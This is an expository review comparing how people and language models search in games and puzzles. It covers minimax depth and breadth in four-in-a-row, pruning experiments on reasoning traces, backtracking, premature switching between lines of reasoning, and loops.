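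## Branching and depth in human and model search

Researchers have studied both people and language models playing the board game four-in-a-row, which allows one of the most direct comparisons of how they search. Practised human players seem to look several moves ahead and act on what they find. Models also write out some lookahead, but their choices suggest that they make little use of it. However, the evidence about people and models comes from very different methods, so the contrast is less certain than it looks from the numbers.

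### Minimax on a small tree

Breadth is the number of alternatives a player considers from one position. Depth is the number of steps the player looks ahead, which game researchers count in plies, a ply being one move by one player. Suppose White is to move and considers three moves, A, B and C. The number beside each position is a score for how good it looks to White at a glance:

```
White to move
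  |
  |-- A  (6)
  |     |-- Black replies A1  (-1)
  |     |       |-- White answers A1a  (-3)
  |     |       |-- White answers A1b  (1)
  |     |-- Black replies A2  (5)
  |
  |-- B  (4)
  |     |-- Black replies B1  (3)
  |     |-- Black replies B2  (4)
  |
  |-- C  (2)
```

The breadth at the start is three. The greatest depth is also three, along the line from A through A1 to one of White's replies.

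Minimax is the standard way to turn such a tree into a choice. It assumes that each player will pick whatever is best for that player, and it works backwards from the ends of the lines:

1. After A1 it is White's turn. White would choose A1b, so A1 is worth 1.
2. After A it is Black's turn. Black would choose A1, which is worth 1 to White, over A2, which is worth 5. So A is worth 1, although at a glance it scored 6.
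3. After B, Black would choose B1, so B is worth 3.
4. White has considered no replies to C, so C keeps its score of 2.

White therefore plays B. Passing values back to the first move in this way is called backup. A player who skipped it and compared only the positions right after A, B and C would play A and run into A1.

An incomplete tree can lead to a bad choice. If White had overlooked A1, A would have scored 5 and White would have played it. The comparison with C is also uneven, because C's score does not yet account for any reply.

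### How far ahead people look

Psychologists disagree about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. Chess is so complex that it is hard to estimate how far ahead players look, while many laboratory tasks are too small for anyone to look far ahead. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a game of intermediate complexity. In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing a piece on any free square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins.

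The researchers could not observe people's search trees directly, so they inferred them by adjusting a program until it predicted people's moves as well as possible. The program scores positions by features such as unblocked pairs and threes, searches ahead from them, and backs up the values by minimax. The reported depth is how far the adjusted program searches. According to Chen and colleagues, this depth is between 4 and 6 plies and increases with expertise, and the searching program predicted people's moves better than one that judged only the position after the first move. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, also interprets the result to mean that players search more deeply as they improve.

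An inferred depth could be an artefact of the program used to infer it. The best evidence against this is that the program also fits data other than moves. In a preprint of the study, Van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) checked the program against response times and eye movements. According to the abstract of a University of Oxford talk on this research, *Human planning in large state spaces*, the program also predicts mouse movements and moves in unfamiliar positions.

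*Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose* (Cheyette, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection. The program's trees contain hundreds of positions, whereas memory research suggests that people can hold only between several and a few tens of bits of information at once. The paper's experiments used Minesweeper, in which players work out from numbered clues where mines lie. As a board went on, players who could not see the squares they had already solved became less accurate relative to players who could. A program with a memory of about 14 bits also predicted players' behaviour better than one with unlimited memory.

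This objection applies more to the size of the inferred trees than to their depth. A player who follows one line at a time and returns to the base position between lines never has to hold the whole tree in memory, only the current line, which at a depth of six plies is six moves long.

Collins and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, found that people who are new to a game search differently, imagining play quickly and without much depth. Chen and colleagues describe this as sensible because it gives reasonable accuracy for little effort. Deep search therefore seems to come with practice, so whether models search less deeply than people depends partly on which people they are compared with.

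### A tournament of 27 models

Chen and colleagues had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against each other. Every pair played four games, taking turns to move first, for a total of 1,404 games. At each turn a model received the board as a line of text, wrote its reasoning and gave the coordinates of its move. The 14 models with complete traces supplied 9,696 traces from 1,092 of the games.

GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree that included only the moves explicitly considered in the trace. To check these conversions, a person drew trees for 140 traces by hand. The two sets of trees had a similarity score of 0.956 out of 1 and matched exactly in 75% of cases, and the median mismatch was a single node. GPT-5 found 97% of the first moves but only 84% of the moves four plies deep. It also added spurious deep moves at about the same rate as it missed real ones, so its errors did not make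 the trees systematically too shallow.

The hand-drawn trees contain 800 first moves, 186 replies and 164 deeper moves. On average, a trace considered almost six candidate moves but little more than one reply by the opponent, so most candidates had no reply.

For each model, Chen and colleagues averaged the greatest search depth it reached on each turn. These averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78, well below the 4 to 6 plies inferred for people. Models that built larger trees won more often, and this was also true within model families. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, likewise searched more and won more on its high reasoning setting than on its medium one.

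Breadth seems to explain the advantage. When the researchers predicted win rates from breadth and depth together, breadth was a significant predictor (p = 0.0025) and depth was not (p = 0.82). The test is fairly weak because there were only 14 models, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply. Every model averaged fewer than four plies, so the test could not have detected a benefit from depth that begins at the depths inferred for people.

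### Four backup rules

The researchers then asked which use of the tree best predicts the move a model plays. They compared four rules that score positions in the same way, by counting pairs, threes and fours and favouring pieces near the centre, but use the scores differently. The table applies the rules to the example above and adds D, a legal move that White never considered but that would score 7.

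| Rule | How it values a first move | Values | Most likely move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | Minimax over the whole tree | A 1, B 3, C 2 | B |
| Myopic | Score right after the move, ignoring everything deeper | A 6, B 4, C 2 | A |
| Discount | A mixture of the position's own score and the value backed up from below | A 3, B 3.5, C 2 | B |
| No-tree | Score right after every legal move, considered or not | A 6, B 4, C 2, D 7 | D |

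The discount rule has a weight, γ, between 0 and 1. The value of a position is (1 − γ) times its own score plus γ times the best or worst value among the positions below it, depending on whose turn it is. The table uses γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.2 the deeper positions count for less, and A wins by 4.68 to 3.8. The rule is the same as the myopic rule at γ = 0 and the full-tree rule at γ = 1.

Each rule then turns its values into probabilities. A move's probability is proportional to e raised to its value, so myopic values of 6, 4 and 2 become about 87%, 12% and 2%. For each pair of language model and rule, the researchers chose the scoring weights that made the model's moves as probable as possible.

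The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable data. On turns where the two rules predicted different moves, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. For people, however, the searching program had beaten the myopic one.

The trees helped in one way, since every rule that used them beat the no-tree rule. The gain was largest for models that considered few moves. For those models, choosing which moves to consider seems to be the decisive step.

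Chen and colleagues also checked whether their method was biased towards the myopic rule. They generated artificial moves from each rule, and the fitting procedure identified the true rule both times for 12 of the 13 models. They also replaced the scoring features, which came from research on people, with counts of each side's pieces in every possible line of four. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models. But γ was no longer near zero for three of them, reaching 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B on its medium setting, so a few models may give some weight to deeper positions.

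"Myopic" is also a slightly misleading name. The score after White's move counts Black's threats, including any unblocked three, which would let Black win on the next turn. A rule that gives this threat enough weight avoids losing on the next ply without examining any replies. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

A more serious problem is that the full-tree rule may be biased against the moves a model studies most closely. Most candidates in these trees have no reply below them, so the rule scores them right after the player's own move, when they look best, but scores the others after the opponent has answered. If a model examines its favourite move most carefully, the rule will tend to mark down the move the model goes on to play. The checks with artificial moves and different features do not remove this problem. A model might also use deep lines only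 to reject a move that turns out to lose, which none of the four rules describes. Chen and colleagues allow that models may use their trees in some way other than minimax.

### Deleting branches from the trace

The pruning experiment does not depend on any of these rules. Chen and colleagues took traces from three models, deleted parts of them, and had each model immediately choose a move again from the remaining text. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every paragraph by its purpose, the candidate move it concerned and the depth of the moves it mentioned. The researchers always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since the model could otherwise copy its answer from them. Deleting only those paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns.

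They then deleted the whole branch about the chosen move, including any paragraph that compared that move with others. As a control, they did the same for the largest branch about a move the model had not chosen. Finally, they put some paragraphs back. The table gives the share of turns on which each of the three models changed its move:

| What the researchers did | Chosen branch | Largest unchosen branch |
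|---|---|---|
| Deleted the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Put back paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Also put back paragraphs that mention only replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The written reasoning affects the choice, since deleting the chosen branch changed the move far more often than deleting another large branch. Other factors also matter, because the models still chose the same move in 40% to 68% of turns after the whole branch was deleted. The shallow paragraphs alone restored nearly all of the effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallow evaluation of each move drives the choice and that deeper lookahead has a negligible effect.

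The experiment shows only that a model no longer needs the deep lines once it has written its verdict on a move. It leaves open whether those lines influenced the verdict. A paragraph that mentions only a first move may well be a verdict, such as a remark that the move looks strong. If the model reached that verdict by looking three plies ahead, restoring it also restores the result of the deep search. To test whether the deep lines influenced the verdict, researchers could cut the trace just before it, delete the deep lines or replace them with a false refutation, and let the model continue.

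### Different trees and a single game

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing their trees with the human ones requires caution. The human trees contain whatever search best explains people's moves, even if nobody could have put it into words, whereas the model trees contain only what the models wrote. A model may evaluate a continuation without writing it down. The difference between 1.78 plies and 4 to 6 plies therefore reflects differences in both the players and the methods of measurement. Researchers could separate the two by fitting the human program to the models' moves, or by extracting trees from people thinking aloud as they play.

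Written trees can also mislead by omitting a model's errors about the board. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined the traces of a model trained on noughts and crosses. In one trace, the model planned ahead conditionally, working out where its opponent would have to block, and chose a perfect move, but it also gave the wrong number of pieces and the wrong contents for the rows. A tree that recorded only the coordinates of moves would show the sound lookahead without these errors.

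Practised players may also be the wrong comparison for the models. Chen and colleagues chose four-in-a-row partly because models are less likely to have memorised it than chess or Go. If the game is new to the models, their closest human counterparts are the newcomers studied by Collins and colleagues, whose search is also flat. The models would still differ from newcomers because they write out deep lines that they appear not to use.

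Chinese chess provides similar evidence. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested 12 models on 119 endgames in which the model could force checkmate. The models could try out lines of up to eight plies on a copy of the board, supplying both their own moves and the opponent's replies. Longer lines were not associated with more wins. GPT-5.5, which had the second-highest win rate at 9.0%, looked only one ply ahead in 71.9% of its simulations. Mistral Large 3 averaged 3.9 plies per line and won 3 of 357 games.

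But these endgames do require depth. The models' average success fell from 11.1% when checkmate was five plies away to 1.8% when it was eleven. When a model opened with a strong chess engine's preferred move, it won only 13.9% of the time. A model that picks good moves from a shallow search will often start correctly and then make a mistake later.

### Whether simulated positions can be trusted

Ignoring deep positions might be sensible if a model tracks the board less accurately with each imagined move, since its judgement of a position four plies ahead may then be unreliable. Chen and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation of their result. How well it explains the result depends on how quickly the errors build up.

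Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured this on tasks where a model must keep track of an exact state, such as the order of a row of items after a series of swaps. Accuracy was 78% at a depth of 10 steps and 34% at 30, and beyond 50 it was close to guessing. Guo and colleagues explain the decline with a simple formula, in which the chance of an error grows with each step. With their figures for GPT-4o, an older model, the chance of an error at step d is 0.02 + 0.001d. The probability of still being right after m steps is then at most

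exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1)).

This gives 94% for 3 steps, 87% for 6, 78% for 10 and 34% for 30, in line with the direct measurements. Of the states that models claimed to have reached at a depth of 5, 93% were actually reachable.

The trees in four-in-a-row were mostly one to three plies deep, and errors in tracking the board should still be rare at that depth. Tracking should also be easier than in the swapping task, since each move adds one piece and leaves the others in place. Tracking errors are therefore a poor explanation for why models would ignore positions two or three plies ahead, though they might explain why models don't search much further.

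Simulated positions can become inaccurate sooner in a more complicated game. In Chinese chess, where pieces capture and block one another, Chai and colleagues found that 32.3% of the simulations ended in an illegal move. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, when commenting on chess without tools, wrote plausible continuations that became inconsistent after several moves.

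A model can also represent the position perfectly and still be wrong about the opponent. In Chinese chess, the real opponent departed from the simulated line in 49.3% of the cases that Chai and colleagues could compare. Not all of these predictions were mistakes, because a losing player may have several equally bad replies. Still, the departures are a good reason not to rely on a single predicted reply, which is often all these models consider in four-in-a-row. The sensible remedy would be to consider more replies, as minimax requires.

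Guo and colleagues argue that the decline reflects a limit in the design of today's language models. Accuracy in their main group of models fell to 50% at between 19 and 31 steps. Training one small model on 5,000 ideal solutions improved it by only 3.2%, but one small model is weak evidence for a general limit. Performance also depends heavily on the conditions in which a model works. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model kept track of a calculation through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on the ones before, but only when the software passed its earlier reasoning back to it at every turn. Without that reasoning, the same model with the same prompt and input mostly failed.

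A solver can fail at depth without accumulating errors along the way. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested models on chains of reasoning about what another player will do in response to what they do, and so on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on the longer chains mainly because it made them the wrong length, rather than because it got individual steps wrong. A search can stop too early even when the solver could have done the next step correctly.

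### Branching and merging outside games

In games, branches are alternatives, since a player can make only one move at a time. In other problems, a trace can branch without any search. For example, a proof that treats even and odd numbers separately has two branches, but the solver needs both and merges them by combining their results. A tree cannot show this merge, because each of its nodes has at most one parent.

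Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, represent reasoning traces as directed acyclic graphs, in which links run only forwards and a node may have several parents. They split each trace into steps and use a language model to identify which earlier steps each new one follows from. A branch is a step with several continuations, and a merge is a step that draws on several earlier ones. They then collapse each run of steps without branches or merges into a single node.

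How often a trace branches or merges depends on these choices. The language model chooses only among steps on the current main branch and a few endpoints of other branches, which keeps its input short. If a step draws on the middle of an old branch, the graph will miss that merge. Zeng and colleagues found that branching also varies with the task. Branch counts from these graphs are therefore not comparable with the six or so candidate moves per trace in four-in-a-row.

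Zhang and colleagues used the graphs to train a program that judges which of two traces shows better reasoning. Using this program to choose among a model's traces improved results by up to 19.3%. One criterion was avoiding unnecessary branching, but others concerned the correctness and wording of individual steps, so the gain does not show how much branching matters.

Breadth and depth are defined in yet another way in work on logical proofs. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, assembled over 23 million logical statements with proofs and trained models to decide whether each statement is true. They define breadth as the number of different statements of a given size in a family, which measures the variety of problems rather than the number of alternatives considered from one state. They define depth as the number of distinct states in the proof, including those visited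 before backtracking, which is closer to the usual meaning.

Tong and colleagues trained some models to write a proof before answering and others to answer directly. They trained both on statements with shorter proofs and tested them on statements with longer ones. Writing a proof generally helped on varied problems with fairly short proofs. On problem families with little variety, answering directly worked better, by as much as 50 percentage points on the family with the deepest proofs.

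A summary of this work by Harvard's Kempner Institute, *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), attributes the failure to long traces diluting the information the model needs. That explanation comes from a much simpler task, in which a small network followed chains of symbols. Doubling the network's width let the direct version handle chains twice as long, but the version with traces could handle chains only about 1.4 times as long. On the logical statements, Tong and colleagues point to another cause. The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes than the direct models, but they often failed to finish on deep problems. They had also learned from ready-made proofs, so a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to develop its own traces might fail less often or differently.

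## Backtracking in human and model search

A search more than a step or two deep will sometimes reach a dead end, and the solver then has to back out. Simon and Newell argued that people back out the way they do because their short-term memory is small. If so, a model that can reread its whole trace need not back out the same way. Checking whether models do is hard, because most of the text that looks like backtracking in a model's trace isn't backtracking.

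### Four things that look alike

Backtracking means abandoning the current state and continuing from an earlier one. Solvers use much the same words for three other events. The invented lines below show a solver trying to make 24 from 2, 4, 6 and 9.

| What the solver does | Trace line | Where the next step starts |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to an earlier state | "9 times 2 is 18, plus 6 is 24, but the 4 is left over. Back to the four numbers: 9 minus 6 is 3." | The earlier state |
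| Corrects a slip | "9 times 4 is 32, no, 36, so now 36, 2 and 6." | The same step, with the right result |
| Re-checks a result | "9 times 4 is 36. Wait, is it? Yes, 36." | The current state, unchanged |
| Announces a change of mind without making one | "Starting with 9 times 4 won't work, let me try something else. So, 36, 2 and 6: 36 over 2 is 18." | The current state, as if the announcement were missing |

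The corrected slip is a borderline case because the solver does leave one state for another. But the solver still wants to multiply 9 by 4, so only the return, not the correction, is evidence of how the solver chooses between alternatives.

A coder can't distinguish these events by their opening words and has to look at what the solver does next. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a project on training models to reason efficiently, applies part of this approach by coding a step that checks a result as verification and only a step that reverses course as backtracking. Its rules also count backtracking only when the model explicitly abandons the failed line, so they would miss cases where the model goes back without saying so.

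### How often models really go back

Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, sorted the sentence openings in 44,662 traces from 12 models into seven groups. One group, which they called backtracking, typically has openings such as "wait" and "wait, no". They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 1,294 of these passages from traces on graduate-level science questions. In 85.4% of them, the model was re-checking a single calculation, fact or claim. In 12.8% it reopened one part of the problem, and in 1.6%, or about 21 passages, it abandoned its strategy.

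A solver can return to an earlier state without abandoning the whole strategy, so some of the 12.8% may also be real returns. Returns would then make up between 1.6% and about 14% of the passages. This estimate depends on one judge and one set of questions, and it leaves out returns that don't begin with such a phrase.

Re-checking also dominates once a model has reached an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located every candidate answer in traces from eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the passages between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. However, this method cannot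 detect backtracking before the first answer, when a solver does most of its searching.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in a trace. They collected more than a million traces from small Qwen and Llama models during training on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o found a change of strategy in about 6.3% of the traces, and those traces were usually less accurate than the rest. The true share may be higher, because the procedure recorded no change unless the trace contained a cue phrase. When the researchers themselves prompted a model to reconsider answers it was unsure of, accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose by 8.41 points. So reconsidering can help, even though the models' own changes of strategy seldom did.

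A model can also change its answer without writing any text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in internal steps rather than text, and tracked which multiple-choice answer it favoured at each step. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps, then favoured another for at least three and finished with that one. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the others. In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which suggests that the model was rejecting a superficial match. However, a change of answer does not necessarily involve a return to an earlier state.

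### Progressive deepening and scan-and-search

The best-known human pattern of backtracking is progressive deepening, the habit among de Groot's chess players of returning to the base position after each line of moves. Simon and Newell describe the players' search trees as sets of lines with few side branches. The players followed each line until they reached a position they could judge.

When people record the current state outside their heads, for example by writing down each step of a problem, they nearly always continue from where they are and back up only when they find themselves "in serious trouble". A chess player can't use the board this way, because the rules forbid trying out a move and taking it back. The player has to hold the imagined position in memory, and so keeps a base position in mind and returns to it when a line turns out badly.

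Simon and Newell explain both habits by the limits of short-term memory. A system with ample memory could instead use a strategy they call scan-and-search:

1. From a list of all the states reached so far, pick the most promising.
2. Explore a few continuations from it for a short distance, judge the new states and add them to the list. Then return to step 1.

Suppose a player is considering moves A and B, and A looks better. Three moves into A, the position looks slightly worse than the one after B. A scan-and-search program switches to B at once. If B then looks worse, the program resumes A at the third move. A player who uses progressive deepening follows A until it can be judged, and then returns to the position on the board. Someone solving a written problem stays with A until it fails.

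Scan-and-search has the advantage of repeatedly comparing a line of search with the alternatives, in case one that started well stops looking promising. People can't do this because they store information in long-term memory too slowly.

Simon and Newell's evidence that memory is the cause is indirect. They mainly contrast people, who did not use scan-and-search in any of the tasks studied, with a chess program that did. A more direct test would be to give people a written list of every state they had reached, with their own evaluation of each, and see whether they began to jump between lines of search.

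### What the theory predicts for models

A reasoning model already has such a list, since every state it writes down stays in its trace. If people return to a base position or keep going until they are in trouble because of limited short-term memory, a model doesn't have to do either. It could resume any earlier line from the middle whenever that line became the most promising.

The theory implies only that models could use scan-and-search. They might still search like people, for example because they learned from human writing. They might also make poor use of their own earlier text in a very long trace.

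Some traces resemble progressive deepening. In four-in-a-row, models followed few of their candidate moves further, so their search trees consist mostly of short lines from the base position. But the trees don't record the order of visits, so a model that moved back and forth between lines could have produced the same tree.

### How training encourages backtracking

Models seem to learn backtracking from examples and keep doing it because it is rewarded. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

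The researchers looked for four habits in the traces: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four before training, while Llama showed much less of them. The researchers then trained Llama on example solutions that showed these habits and applied reinforcement learning again. This time Llama did as well as Qwen, even when the examples all showed the right habits but ended in wrong answers. Examples with placeholder text of the same length left it at around 30% to 35%, so the extra length alone did not explain the gain. During reinforcement learning, Llama backtracked and verified more, and used the other two habits less.

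Gandhi and colleagues define backtracking as explicitly revising an approach after detecting an error. Their examples therefore include both a statement that an attempt failed and a return to try something else, and the experiment can't show which of the two matters. A change late in Qwen's training suggests that the return matters. At first, Qwen commented on its attempts, noting for example that a product was too high. Later it stopped commenting and tried one solution after another until it found one that worked. An annotator who counted such comments would have wrongly concluded that Qwen was searching less.

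Trying one complete solution after another also looks more like returning to a base position than like scan-and-search. But a Countdown solution has only a few operations, so starting over takes little work. The task alone may explain this pattern, even if memory and human examples play no role.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in *CEDAR-GRPO*, which trained models to find the best explanation for a set of observations. None of the rewards were for backtracking itself. In a model with 7 billion parameters, rewarding only correct answers raised the average backtracking score from 0.69 to 0.93. Adding rewards for covering the evidence and for reasoning from evidence to explanation raised it to 1.09.

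That score counts any admission of error followed by a change of direction, so it may include corrections of small mistakes. When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, its score for exploring different explanations fell slightly, from 1.22 to 1.16. A model that backtracks more while considering fewer alternatives is probably correcting itself more rather than searching more widely. This would also fit d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's finding that changes of strategy did not become more common during training.

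Training on examples of reflection can also improve a model's first answers. Kang and colleagues trained models on traces cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth. The models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

### Leaving a promising line too early

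Backtracking is useful only if the solver does it at the right time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, argue that early reasoning models often abandoned a line of reasoning too soon. They studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on hard mathematics and science problems, and used another model to split each trace wherever the line of reasoning actually changed. On average, wrong answers contained 418% more switches and 225% more tokens than right ones.

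This doesn't by itself show that switching causes errors. Harder problems produce more switches and more wrong answers, and a solver with no good ideas will try many approaches. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the abandoned lines of reasoning could have worked. They gave each line and the problem's correct answer to two other models, and counted the line as correct if either model was fully confident that it could lead to that answer. By this test, over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one correct line.

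Judging errors could account for much of the 70%. In a check on 90 examples, the judges recognised 81.8% of the incorrect lines, so they wrongly passed about 18%. If their errors were independent, a response made up of ten incorrect lines would have an 87% chance of containing at least one that they passed. Errors on a single problem are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real chance would be lower.

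The researchers also changed the models' behaviour directly, which gives better evidence. During the first 600 tokens of each line, they subtracted 3 from the model's internal score for words that introduce a switch, such as "alternatively". This makes the odds of such a word about 20 times lower. The table shows the effect on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Switching words per response |
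|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every case, so at least some of the switches were harmful. But the model whose switching fell least gained the most, while DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point even though its switching words fell by more than half. Models probably differ in how many of their switches are mistakes. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 72.4% when it was merely asked to complete every idea before moving on.

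*SmartSwitch* (2025) later found the same tendency in other models. These models abandoned lines of reasoning after fewer than 100 tokens more often when the problem was harder and when their answer was wrong.

Premature switching fits neither of the patterns Simon and Newell describe. People who work with a written record stay with a line of reasoning until it is in serious trouble, whereas these models left lines that were going well. A scan-and-search program might also leave such a line early, but it would return once the alternatives looked worse. In Wang and colleagues' example, QwQ began with a sound approach, wrote about 7,270 more tokens across 24 further lines of reasoning, and ended with a guess, even though it could still reread the sound approach in its trace. Being able to look back at earlier states evidently doesn't ensure that a model will judge them well or return to the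 best one.

Correct and wrong traces also differ in when they backtrack. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, produce 100 traces for each of 60 competition problems and then score every line for how strongly it backtracked. On the 2024 problems, the first moderate backtrack came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. In the last twentieth of the trace, 4% to 5% of lines were backtracks in correct traces, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones.

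A model can therefore revise early and still succeed. The difference at the end is partly to be expected, since a model that has found the right answer has less reason to keep revising. The scores also combine returns with re-derivations and retracted conclusions, so they can't show whether the model was still exploring in the wrong traces or just repeating itself.

### Where correct solutions fall in puzzle traces

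*The Illusion of Thinking*, which researchers at Apple published in June 2025, avoids the need for a judge, because a simulator checked each solution in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces. The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding pieces, and the pattern changed as they did:

- **Small puzzles:** Correct solutions often came early, before the wrong ones. In the Tower of Hanoi with one to four discs, its solutions tended to get worse as the trace went on.
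- **Medium puzzles:** Wrong solutions came first and correct ones mostly late. With five to seven discs, the solutions improved slightly over the course of the trace.
- **Large puzzles:** With eight or more discs, almost no solution was correct at any point. In failed attempts, the model often fixed on an early wrong solution and used up the rest of its tokens.

Continued search therefore helped on medium puzzles. The result for small puzzles appears to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that models mostly repeat their first answer. The way solutions were counted may explain the difference. The Apple study recorded each unique solution once, so a model that found the right solution and confirmed it five times would add only one correct entry, while a single faulty re-check would add a wrong one. The later wrong solutions could therefore be mistakes in re-checking as well as real attempts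 at an alternative.

The study's wider claims drew more criticism. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and the models began to write less near that point. The researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, six or more pairs of people cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet the study scored every attempt as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism.

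The comment also objects to grading that allows no mistakes. If a model gets each token right with probability *p* and cannot correct itself, its chance of getting all *T* tokens right is *p^T*. At 99.99% accuracy per token, a 10,000-token solution has no errors less than 37% of the time. Similarly, eight discs require at least 255 moves, and a solver that made each move correctly 99% of the time would finish without an error in only about 8% of attempts. Failure on large puzzles may therefore reflect errors in carrying out a known procedure rather than a failure of search.

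Some of the original result survives these objections. The model also failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Solution length can't explain that difference. Another objection was that the models had run out of tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No response reached the limit, so it was not the main constraint there.

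These objections don't affect the findings for small and medium puzzles, where solutions exist and are short. But those findings describe one model from February 2025, and later models may distribute their correct solutions quite differently.

### Fewer branches in a stronger model

Models from 2026 do differ in how much they branch. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, compared reasoning text from four of them on 80 competition mathematics problems. They divided each solution into stages and drew a tree with a new node for every visit to a stage, including repeat visits. Width is the largest number of nodes at any one stage, and depth is the furthest stage reached. The table gives medians, with the range of the middle half of the problems in brackets:

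| Model | Correct answers | Width | Depth | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.8% | 5 (3–9) | 11 (9–15) | 27 (18–44) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.3% | 12 (5–19) | 11 (10–13) | 60 (30–90) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 22 (5–44) | 12 (9–14) | 96 (29–220) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.3% | 29 (9–49) | 13 (10–15) | 136 (45–235) |

All four models went through about the same number of stages, but the more accurate ones had narrower trees. All four also divided their text among planning, exploring, verifying and other activities in broadly similar proportions, so Astra did not save space by dropping a whole kind of activity, such as verification.

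Width overstates the number of alternatives, because two checks at the same stage add as many nodes as two rival approaches. The ranges are also wide. On a quarter of the problems, Opus had a width of 5 or less, so it too could reason almost linearly. The link between accuracy and narrow trees could easily be a coincidence, since there are only four models, from two companies.

Luo and colleagues say they can't determine whether the text reflects the models' internal reasoning or is only a useful stand-in for it. This uncertainty matters most for Astra, which often leaves routine steps unwritten. Astra may also consider and reject alternatives without writing them down, in which case its search would be wider than the tree shows.

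If Astra does search less, memory may not be the reason. How often a solver backtracks depends mostly on how well its heuristics suit the problem. A good heuristic leaves few wrong turns to undo, as in DONALD + GERALD. The memory explanation is about where a solver goes after it abandons a line of search, but counting nodes at each stage doesn't show whether Astra resumed its best earlier line or started over.

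## Loops in human and model search

A solver who backs up to an earlier state may take the same wrong path again, and one who keeps doing so is in a loop. Loops are hard to identify from repetition in the trace alone, because plenty of useful work is also repetitive and a solver can loop without ever repeating a sentence.

### Three kinds of repetition

A solver can repeat three different things:

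1. The text, by writing the same run of words again.
2. The position, by coming back to the same arrangement of pieces or the same claim in a proof, perhaps in different words.
3. The state of knowledge, by coming back to the same position without having learned anything that bears on what to do next.

Only the third is a loop in the classical sense, where a state is what the solver knows. Remembering the earlier visit does not by itself count as learning something.

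Someone who proves a theorem a second time by another method repeats a position but is not in a loop, because they return to the same claim with new evidence for it.

Repeating a failed calculation to find the mistake is harder to classify. The solver learns something only if the second attempt could have come out differently. Suppose a calculation goes wrong 10% of the time. If mistakes are independent, two attempts that agree leave roughly a 1% chance of error. If the second attempt is bound to repeat any mistake in the first, the chance stays at 10%. One repeat is usually reasonable, but a fifth pass through the same steps to the same result is a loop.

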